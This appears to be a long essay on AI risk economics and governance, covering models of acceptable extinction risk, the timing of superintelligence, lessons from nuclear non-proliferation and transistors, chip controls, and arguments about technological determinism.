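The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for the United States today. This value rises as people grow richer, and once it reaches the ratio of growth to risk, more growth isn't worth the risk.

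If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, that ratio is 10. Since life today is worth only 6, the planner starts using AI. How long the planner continues depends on *γ*:

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

A planner for whom every doubling is equally good accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If *γ* is 2, the acceptable risk is less than 5%. Doubling the yearly danger to 2% reduces the ratio to 5, and the planner then refuses to use AI at all, whatever *γ* is.

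When *γ* is above 1, even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a large risk of extinction. In Jones's example with *γ* equal to 2, present well-being is 6 units and infinite consumption would raise it to 7, so a planner offered infinite consumption at once should refuse any extinction risk above one in seven. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds a threshold at *γ* = 1. The planner in that model tolerates very little extinction risk when *γ* is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but when *γ* is 1 or below, the tolerable risk is much larger and increases with growth.

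This makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model an awkward argument for risky AI. In the model, growth ends in safety only if *γ* is above 1. But if *γ* is well above 1, people who are already fairly rich have little to gain from the consumption AI would bring, and should accept only a small risk to get it.

Jones found an important exception, which is that the acceptable risk would be far higher if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, but an extra decade of healthy life remains valuable to them. The benefit from AI and the loss from extinction would then both be measured in years of life.

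Jones's simplest model also assumes that society is perfectly safe once it stops using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this assumption in earlier work. If other dangers remain and AI could reduce them, the acceptable risk from AI is higher than in his table. The acceptable risk is lower if growth continues without AI, because the planner can become richer without taking that risk.

### Clancy's returns to science

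Other technologies can be both beneficial and dangerous in the same way. The economist Matt Clancy, who ran innovation policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, studied the case of biology in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He had thought it obvious that faster science was good, until he began to wonder whether it would also help people engineer pandemics.

Clancy counts the ordinary benefits of science in health and income, and assumes that discoveries take 20 years to become technology. In *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, an interview about the work, he says it seems plausible to him that each dollar spent on science yields about $70 of benefit. He also checked his framework against his own life. It implies that 40 years of progress at 1% a year should have made his life 20% to 30% better than if he had been born 40 years earlier. After thinking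 about remote work, audiobooks and vaccines, he found this believable.

Clancy weighs these benefits against a "time of perils", which begins when new biological tools become available to people who want to do harm. An extra year of scientific progress brings forward both the benefits and the start of this period, so the world has one more year of raised mortality. He took estimates of the danger from superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, and from experts in the field.

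Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, through a nuclear war or the arrival of very powerful AI, for example, that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. His model excludes what happens after such a change, so benefits and harms 50 years away count for about 36% of their full value, and those a century away for about 13%. Clancy cares about people in the distant future but doubts that anyone can tell whether today's science policy will help them. A total utilitarian who thought they could tell would give much more weight to a small increase in the chance of extinction.

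Faster growth lowers existential risk only if it ends the dangerous period earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth reduces risk because society leaves each dangerous stage sooner. In Clancy's model, faster science brings on the dangerous period sooner but doesn't end it any sooner, because the 2% chance of a new era stays the same.

Clancy considered whether better science could make the perils less deadly. He assumed that an extra year of science would reduce the danger about as much as a year of research now reduces deaths from all causes, and found that this made little difference. Scientists can respond quickly to an emergency, and after the COVID-19 pandemic began, about one research paper in 20 came to be about the disease. But the research behind the mRNA vaccines had begun decades earlier, and AIDS took many years to bring under control.

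It may also be too late to reduce the danger by slowing science. If the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen is already scattered through published papers, AI may soon be able to assemble it whatever happens to science funding. Clancy thought there was about an even chance that this knowledge had already been published. In that case, he would not slow science, because more of it would bring the usual benefits without adding to the danger.

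### The best time to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the interests of living people, 23 years after *Astronomical Waste*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery, much as one of Elmore's readers compared building AGI to a bone marrow transplant.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once increases average life expectancy when

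(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. This extraordinary figure comes from the extraordinary prize. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also delay launching AI while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's second model weighs this gain in safety against the deaths that occur during the delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. On this calculation, people should then launch despite that chance of killing everyone, because waiting another year would lose more lives on average than it saved.

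These results change if people value distant years less than near ones. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. If the risk never falls, they should never launch. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, he again finds that they should launch immediately in both cases.

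In more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study. For many parameter values, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He notes that people's interests conflict, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

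In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Many readers will share his reaction to the 97% figure. A person may prefer 40 fairly secure years of life to a small chance of 1,400, and may also care whether their grandchildren and their country continue to exist. Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled the question, since he considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the future of humanity for other work.

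That omission matters a great deal. If the planner in his second model cares only about humanity's survival, death from old age is no longer a reason to launch AGI sooner. The only reason is that other dangers could destroy civilisation during the wait. If these amount to 0.2% a year, and AGI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 31 years, and the risk at launch is under 2%. On the same assumptions about technology, someone who counts only the lives of existing people would launch after about nine years.

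*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs a one-off danger from AGI against other threats to civilisation. The post concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for a planner concerned with humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a larger one.

### Is standing still dangerous?

If other threats are serious, refusing new technology isn't safe either. Aschenbrenner made this argument to general readers in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* before he wrote the present model with Trammell. A world that stopped inventing would keep its nuclear weapons and its knowledge of pathogens but lose the chance to develop better defences.

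The argument is strongest against a plan to freeze technology permanently. A 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe compounds to 18% over a century and about 86% over a thousand years, so almost any successful route to safety would be better than a permanent freeze.

But people can get better at managing the dangers of technology even if it stops advancing. After the first nuclear weapons were built, governments set up hotlines and signed treaties, and engineers added locks that prevent unauthorised use. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve with time regardless of other technology, and the hazard is *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)². If technology stagnates with *A* fixed at 1, cumulative risk is also 1, and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving indefinitely. Stagnation guarantees catastrophe only if the hazard never falls, or falls too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite.

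Stagnation is also different from stopping one technology, though writers often apply arguments about one to the other. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to criticise "technological pause" in general. *AI acceleration*, a post about the paper's 2024 version, ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", but it also reports that Aschenbrenner sees extreme risks in an international race to superintelligence.

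*Safe Stasis Fallacy* makes a more careful argument. The post agrees that people often wrongly assume that freezing technology would keep society as it is. But it presents a choice between risks, and leaves open whether the safest option is to accelerate, favour protective technologies or shut AI down.

### Separating AGI from everything else

Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent all technology with a single number, *A*. In the 2024 version, they say that their policy-free result covers only "a perfectly balanced acceleration", in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. But vaccines and tools for engineering pathogens may advance at different speeds.

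In their example, the hazard is *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)². If *A* grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazard falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of long-term survival. If technology speeds up so that *A* grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5, while safety measures improve at the same pace as before, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe becomes certain.

In the earlier example, existing dangers have a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year. Now suppose AGI is separate from other technology. Society can continue at its present pace and be safe in 50 years, speed up everything except AGI and be safe in 25, or build AGI, which removes the other dangers within ten years but carries its own risk.

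| Route | Years until safe | One-off risk from AGI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace, no AGI | 50 | None | 9.5% |
| Faster growth, no AGI | 25 | None | 4.9% |
| AGI, low risk | 10 | 1% | 3.0% |
| AGI, moderate risk | 10 | 5% | 6.9% |
| AGI, high risk | 10 | 10% | 11.8% |

Compared with continuing at the present pace, AGI is worth building if its existential risk is below 7.7%. If faster growth without AGI is an option, the limit falls to 3.0%. An AGI with a 5% risk is therefore safer than the present pace but more dangerous than faster growth without it. Progress in other fields weakens the survival case for AGI because it leaves less risk for AGI to reduce. Whether the economy could grow that fast without AGI is a separate question.

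In this example, the argument for general growth supports building AGI only if AGI is quite safe. If AGI is riskier, the argument supports growth without it. The argument could support neither if nearly all the danger came from new inventions, since stopping growth would then be safest. If no other technology could ever remove the existing dangers, AGI would eventually be worth some risk, but people would still have good reason to wait while researchers reduced that risk.

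Many people expect somebody to build AGI eventually. For them, the choice is about timing, and delay leaves humanity exposed to other threats for longer. If those threats carry a 0.2% existential risk each year, a 25-year delay lowers the chance of surviving them by about 4.9%. If building AGI today would carry a 20% risk, the delay is worthwhile as long as it brings that risk below about 16%. Researchers would need to remove only about a fifth of the danger in 25 years, which seems modest if they are making any real progress.

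The effect of delay is harder to judge once AI already poses a continuing danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides the hazard from frontier AI into a part that accumulates with time spent at each level of capability and a part that comes with each increase in capability. In the paper's scenario, the total chance of catastrophe is 75%, and time accounts for half of the cumulative hazard. If researchers learned nothing more about safety, moving twice as fast would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 65%, and moving at half speed would raise it to 87.5%. But if moving at half speed gave researchers time to halve both parts of the hazard, the chance would also fall to about 65%. If present systems are fairly harmless, stopping before capabilities reach dangerous levels would avoid much of the hazard that accumulates with time.

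The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if nobody slows AGI. Clancy imagines that faster science brings a cheap tool for engineering viruses in year nine instead of year ten, while AGI still arrives in year ten. AGI might have shown people how to defend themselves, but now someone could use the tool to cause a catastrophe in the year before AGI arrives. In this scenario, speeding up everything except AGI is a mistake, at least if AGI would be safe and helpful.

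General growth may also bring AGI closer by giving AI companies better chips, cheaper electricity and more money. Suppose that reaching safety in 25 years instead of 50 adds ten percentage points to the chance that someone builds AGI too early, and that such an AGI would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. That would add about five percentage points of extinction risk, cancelling the whole benefit of growing faster. People who want rapid growth to help humanity survive, but who fear AGI, therefore need to know how far other technologies can advance without making AGI easier to build.

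## What do transistors and nuclear weapons show about separating technologies?

Nobody has built AGI yet, so evidence about whether related technologies can advance separately has to come from older ones. In the 1940s, for example, physicists produced the atomic bomb and, less than two and a half years later, the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier made from a solid crystal. Almost every electronic device now contains transistors, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

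Transistors spread everywhere, but most governments never built a nuclear weapon, and the largest bombs disappeared from the arsenals. In 1950, there was an excellent case for the package claim, which would have predicted a different outcome. Both inventions depended on quantum theory, some of the same scientists had worked on both, and the American armed forces were paying for much of the research. A believer could have predicted that by the time cheap electronics were everywhere, every industrial country would have nuclear weapons, and that the bombs would get bigger as the electronics improved. According to this argument, if people could separate these two technologies, then shared science doesn't force anyone to accept technologies as a package.

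### Two inventions from the same physics

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later it destroyed Hiroshima with a bomb equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT. On 16 December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain amplified a signal with a piece of germanium at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

The transistor and bomb projects had close links. Bardeen's doctoral supervisor, Eugene Wigner, had led the group that designed the reactors used to make plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Wartime radar sets needed crystal detectors, so American laboratories learned to purify germanium and silicon, and Bell Labs built on that work. Computing had even closer links to the bomb. The first large problem run on ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann, who wrote that nobody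 could separate useful technologies from harmful ones, had helped to design both the plutonium bomb and the modern computer.

After the war, people treated the two inventions differently. Congress passed a law in 1946 that kept nuclear weapons research secret even from Britain, whose scientists had helped with the bomb. In 1952, Bell Labs taught about forty companies, some of them foreign, how to make transistors for $25,000 each. By the end of 1954, Americans could buy a pocket transistor radio for $49.95.

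Engineers then learned to put many transistors on one chip. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes an Nvidia accelerator, a processor package for AI, with more than 200 billion. The count doubled about 26 times, or roughly once every two years. According to SCSP, an American technology policy group, a leading chip the size of a quarter contains about 60 miles of wiring.

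For a while, the yield of the largest bombs grew even faster. On 30 October 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so the largest yield had doubled about every 17 months since 1945. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons but halved the yield for the test.

No country has tested a larger bomb since. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a yield of up to 1.2 megatons for the B83, the most powerful American bomb of recent decades. The most common warhead on American submarines yields about 90 kilotons. The number of warheads has fallen too, from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles. But the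 total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The stockpiles available for use grew by about 130 warheads in a year.

### How non-proliferation works

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depend on a chokepoint, fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), getting this material has been the main obstacle for most countries that wanted the bomb, much more than getting the knowledge.

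Natural uranium is common, but only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment is difficult because the isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by only about 1%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. Producing that much in a year would take roughly 5,000 centrifuges of Iran's oldest type. A government would struggle to hide a plant of that size, or a reactor for making plutonium.

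Nuclear inspectors check the material at each site against the country's records, seal containers and install cameras. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes the aim as deterring the spread of weapons by detecting misuse early. The inspectors can't physically stop a government from building a bomb, but they can give other governments time to respond. They missed a secret Iraqi programme before 1991, and many countries have since agreed to wider inspections.

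Export controls make nuclear material and equipment harder to buy. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Supplier countries then agreed to common restrictions on nuclear exports.

Security guarantees give governments less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which all had strong industries and dangerous neighbours. It also pressed allies, including South Korea, to stop weapons work. *Can Nuclear Proliferation be Stopped?* counts well over a dozen countries that began weapons programmes and then ended them because they concluded that they were safer without the bomb.

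Two treaties turned parts of this effort into law. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The two superpowers then worked together to prevent the wave of new nuclear states they expected. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls this a tacit partnership, and quotes a forecast that the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five.

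The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026), it counts as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five are supposed to take steps towards giving up their arsenals. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

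The treaty was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an article in *Asterisk*, notes that it had no effective verification and that France and China declined to join. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined, and some of them had active weapons programmes. So the treaty alone can't explain why the bomb spread so slowly in the 1970s.

Controlling enrichment also only partly separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons. Enriching natural uranium to 4.5%, for a power station, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90% used in weapons. A country with a large enrichment plant is therefore fairly close to being able to make a bomb, which is why inspectors watch these plants carefully.

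### The bomb came first

Critics of the example can point out that nobody refused the bomb. The United States built it as fast as it could and used it twice, and governments tried to contain it only later. The transistor was also invented after the bomb, so the history can't show directly what a world without the bomb would have been like.

The transistor would probably have been invented without the bomb, though. Julius Lilienfeld had patented a design for a solid-state amplifier in the 1920s, and Bell Labs was looking for a replacement for its unreliable vacuum tubes before the war. Without the Manhattan Project, the transistor might have come a few years earlier or later.

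Governments also refused some nuclear weapons after 1945. Choosing not to build a weapon is a refusal if the government could build it, even if its neighbours have one. Sweden and Switzerland both studied the bomb seriously and decided against it. In 1954, the American physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, 200 times the size of the later Soviet test, and nobody built it.

This is a good answer to the question of whether a technology must spread once it exists, but a much weaker one to people who fear that the first AGI could kill everyone. The first atomic bomb dropped on a city killed tens of thousands of people, and governments then had decades to write treaties. If the first AGI were as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, limiting it to nine countries would not help. For people who share their fear, the relevant precedents are technologies that were stopped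 before anyone built them.

### Smaller bombs and better guidance

Much of the fall in yields can be explained by the inefficiency of very large bombs rather than by restraint. The distance at which a bomb's blast destroys a building grows with the cube root of its yield, *Y*, so the area destroyed grows with *Y*^(2/3). A 50-megaton bomb flattens only about 14 times the area that a one-megaton bomb does, so fifty separate one-megaton bombs would flatten almost four times as much as the single large one.

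They also matter less when missiles are accurate. Suppose a warhead destroys a missile silo if it lands within a distance *R*, and that half of all warheads land within a distance *m* of their target. The chance of destroying the silo is then

*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*R*/*m*)²).

An American Titan II missile of the 1960s carried about nine megatons and typically missed by about 1.4 kilometres. If its warhead could destroy a silo from one kilometre away, the missile had about a 30% chance of destroying one. On the same assumption, a modern warhead with a twentieth of the yield would have to land within 370 metres of the silo to destroy it. American submarine missiles now typically miss by only about 100 metres, so their chance of destroying it is above 99.9%.

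Better guidance came partly from electronics, so the transistor helped to make bombs smaller. It also made them more useful for attacking an enemy's missiles, which could tempt a government to strike first. Falling yields are therefore not proof that people kept the good technology and left the dangerous one alone.

Nuclear strategy changed too. *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because the risk was so great. The United States moved towards a policy called flexible response, which relied on smaller, shorter-range weapons as an alternative to all-out war.

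The best reply is that the two technologies still didn't advance together in the way the package claim suggests. Transistor counts kept doubling for another six decades, while the largest nuclear yields fell. Politics had some influence, since the 1963 treaty ruled out another test like the Soviet one and the superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. But the generals had mostly lost interest in enormous bombs anyway. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is much better evidence of restraint, because many governments did want them.

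### Missiles and the market for chips

The arms race also did a lot to advance electronics. By the mid-1950s, the American armed forces were paying for roughly half of Bell Labs' transistor research. In 1962, the government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, at an average price of about $50. The Minuteman II, a nuclear missile with a guidance computer built from chips, accounted for about a fifth of the integrated circuits sold in 1965. By 1968, the average price had fallen to a little over $2, and the government was buying less than 40% of the circuits.

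This is the most serious of the objections, because it suggests that a world without nuclear missiles would have had worse computers. It probably would have for a time, though it's harder to say how long. Sales of integrated circuits were nearly doubling each year in the mid-1960s, and a market growing that fast makes up for the loss of a fifth of its customers in about four months. The loss would have been larger in 1962, when there were almost no private buyers. But NASA was also buying huge numbers of chips for the Apollo spacecraft, which needed small computers for much the same reasons as missiles did. The race to the Moon was part of the Cold War, so NASA's demand wasn't fully independent of the missiles.

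A government that wants better chips can also pay for them directly. The chipmakers needed a buyer who would pay $50 for a chip that later cost $2, whether it went into a missile or a hospital scanner. The spread of nuclear weapons to other countries did not help them. Minuteman was an American missile, and the orders for its chips would have been the same if Pakistan and North Korea had never built a warhead.

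Transistors and nuclear weapons are still connected. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and its weapons laboratories use supercomputers to look after the stockpile. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have examined this use. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, recalls that officials cited nuclear weapons when justifying controls on chip exports.

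But the dependence is mostly one-way. Although weapons designers want computers, nobody needs warheads to make computers, so a world that dismantled every nuclear weapon could keep all its chips. A country with excellent chips can design a better bomb, but it still can't build one without fissile material. Chips aren't strictly necessary either, since the designers of the first bombs managed with mechanical calculators and punched-card machines.

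### The nine nuclear states

The separation was far from complete, because the bomb spread to other countries. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, but specialists think it has had them since the late 1960s.

People at the time expected nuclear weapons to spread much further. In 1963, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The difference matters more than it appears to, because the number of pairs that could fight each other grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Today's nine form 36 pairs, while 25 would form 300. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Fewer than one country in twenty has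 nuclear weapons 81 years after the first test.

That record could still get worse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the latest conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks over regional issues in 2015 and 2022.

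The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 for breaching its obligations, though Rowe (2026), in *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for breaching nuclear agreement*, thought meaningful action unlikely. *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that Iran says it has not suspended its treaty commitments, while its hardliners raise the possibility of a bomb. Inspectors and diplomats have had to work continuously to keep the two technologies apart, and one more determined government could undo part of that work. Even so, people have benefited from electronics for decades while most countries have remained without nuclear weapons.

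### If bombs had needed germanium

So the example refutes a sweeping form of the technical version. Two technologies can share a theory, scientists and funding, and one can still spread far more widely than the other. But the separation worked because transistors need no enriched uranium, a physical fact that nobody had chosen.

Bostrom has imagined a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon cheaply. Discussing this idea, Nielsen notes that the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but that physicists had no reason to know beforehand that a bomb would take so much effort. A kiloton of energy would cost about $50,000 at ordinary electricity prices, while Nielsen estimates that the B83 bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton. The weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had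 the plutonium, and controls on that material are the main barrier to making one.

If nuclear bombs had needed the purified germanium used in transistors, governments in 1950 would have had to choose between a transistor industry and non-proliferation, or inspect every radio factory. AGI is much more like this case, because robot makers, biologists and weather forecasters may want the same chips as a company trying to build AGI.

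Better manufacturing helps all of them at once. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that each improvement in chipmaking lets a chip represent a bit of information with less energy and in less space. This helps both hearing aids and data centres training more general AI.

One advantage of chips as a chokepoint is that very few companies can make the best ones. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI, points out that all top AI chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The machines cost around $200 million each, and the Dutch government requires permits to export them. By comparison, about a dozen countries can enrich uranium. Supply is also tight. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies can't get enough chips, and that even older chips such as Nvidia's H200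 use the same limited manufacturing capacity as newer ones.

In other respects, enriched uranium is much easier to control:

| | Bomb-grade material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian demand | Very small | Most of the market |
| Producers | About a dozen countries | A few firms, all dependent on ASML |
| Amount needed | Similar to 1945 | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Making a second one | Needs as much material again | Needs only a copy of the trained model |

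The hardest problem is probably that the amount of computing needed to train a given model keeps falling. Suppose that better algorithms cut it by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and about two in ten years. An inspector can easily find a building with 100,000 chips, but 400 would fit in an ordinary server room. Governments might try to restrict research on algorithms, as they already do with bomb design. But an algorithm that reduces the computing needed to train AGI will often do the same for medical AI.

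Non-proliferation could face a similar problem. Scientists have worked since the 1970s on enriching uranium with lasers, and a cheap method that fit in a small workshop would make current inspections much less useful. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises scientists not to work on it. So far laser enrichment has not proved radically cheaper than centrifuges, which is fortunate, because people improve lasers for many good reasons unrelated to bombs.

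Governments could also control chips as they control uranium, without taking them away from everyone. Granite and seawater contain small amounts of uranium that nobody tries to control. Inspectors concentrate on places where people enrich it or collect it in large quantities. Governments could similarly leave small numbers of chips alone and license only the very large clusters used to train the most advanced models. This would spare most hospitals and universities, at least until algorithms improved enough to make a small cluster dangerous. Manufacturers could also build chips that run only approved software, as games consoles already do.

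Inspectors would still have to decide what they were looking for. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while AI mostly improves by degrees. A government can at least say clearly what a nuclear test is, even though bombs come in many sizes. There may be no such clear point at which an AI model becomes an AGI, and a company could approach the limit through a series of upgrades that each looked harmless.

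A comment under *We can prevent progress* accepts that people have stopped or delayed some technologies but doubts that AI will be one of them. The commenter argues that no earlier case combined a danger with no concrete example, very large economic costs and a need for fast global coordination. Governments negotiating over nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima as an example of the danger, but AGI has no equivalent, and people who fear AGI hope there will never be one.

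The economic point may matter even more. When Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, its consumers had just as much to buy as before, because nuclear weapons have almost no commercial value. A country that gave up AGI might lose new medicines and much of its future growth, if Barnett is right about where growth will come from. Nuclear history is therefore weak evidence about whether governments can hold back a technology that companies and consumers badly want.

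## Can a useful technology be refused for long?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can permanently hold back a technology that companies and consumers badly want. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate every job in the economy. They hold a strong form of technological determinism, here meaning that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream that will eventually reach the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way.

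*Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) uses the same term for the idea that technology alone shapes society, which it says scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected. Rejecting that idea doesn't settle whether an invention was inevitable, because someone can believe that politics decides how a country uses cars and still believe that somebody was always going to invent them.

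### The determinist argument

Barnett and colleagues reason in five steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones, so people can't make them in just any order. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, whoever happens to make it.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at much the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
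4. People manage to give up a technology only if a substitute is nearly as good or the benefits are slow to appear.
5. AI that replaces human workers has no good substitute, and it would quickly give an overwhelming advantage to whoever used it.

They conclude that someone will build this AI, and that everyone else can only choose between helping and waiting.

Their evidence for the second step is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. For the third step, Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztec empire, which had developed separately for over 10,000 years by the time Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigation,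 currency, tax officials and professional armies.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. Many countries restrict nuclear power, but they can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several governments built them despite international pressure. Barnett and colleagues add that Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, and that Britain failed to stop smugglers from taking the designs of its industrial machines abroad. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they think cloning would take decades or even centuries to give any country an advantage.

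They illustrate the fifth step with cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same of virtually every job, so a country that refused this kind of AI would soon fall far behind others.

Mechanize is a company working to bring about the automation its founders call inevitable, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago suspects they stress inevitability because they need recruits. The title refers to John Calvin, the theologian who taught that God decides in advance whom to save, yet preached constantly to win converts. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that would each work for one person.

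Neither interest shows who is right. But Mechanize has a reason to hire engineers only if their work makes automation arrive sooner, so by advertising for them it concedes that engineers who refuse the work delay automation.

### What independent discovery shows

If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would have had cheap aluminium anyway. This is discouraging for a single scientist or company that hopes to prevent AGI by declining to work on it. It is much weaker evidence that a rule binding everyone would fail, because nobody had told Hall and Héroult to stop, and both hoped to make money. Simultaneous discovery shows that an invention had become possible, but not that people had to make or use it.

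Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything that nobody built. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that abandoned technologies are mostly forgotten, so people underestimate how often restraint has happened. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many need further study. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and an early Soviet version of the internet. Some are weak evidence of restraint. A nuclear aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles soon made it unnecessary, so a government unconcerned about safety might also have cancelled it.

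Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations all developed. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows. Even if the historians are right, the Aztecs knew of the wheel for centuries without using it for transport. A determinist can answer that wheels were worth less to the Aztecs than to the Spanish, but then adoption depends on local conditions, which laws and customs can also change.

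Drago also objects that the thesis is unfalsifiable. If every technology people refused was unimportant, and every one they have not yet adopted will come eventually, then no event could count against the thesis. This is a fair objection to anyone who judges a technology's advantage by whether people adopted it. But we can avoid this circular reasoning by estimating the advantage from what people knew at the time, and only then checking whether they adopted the technology.

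### If the end point is fixed

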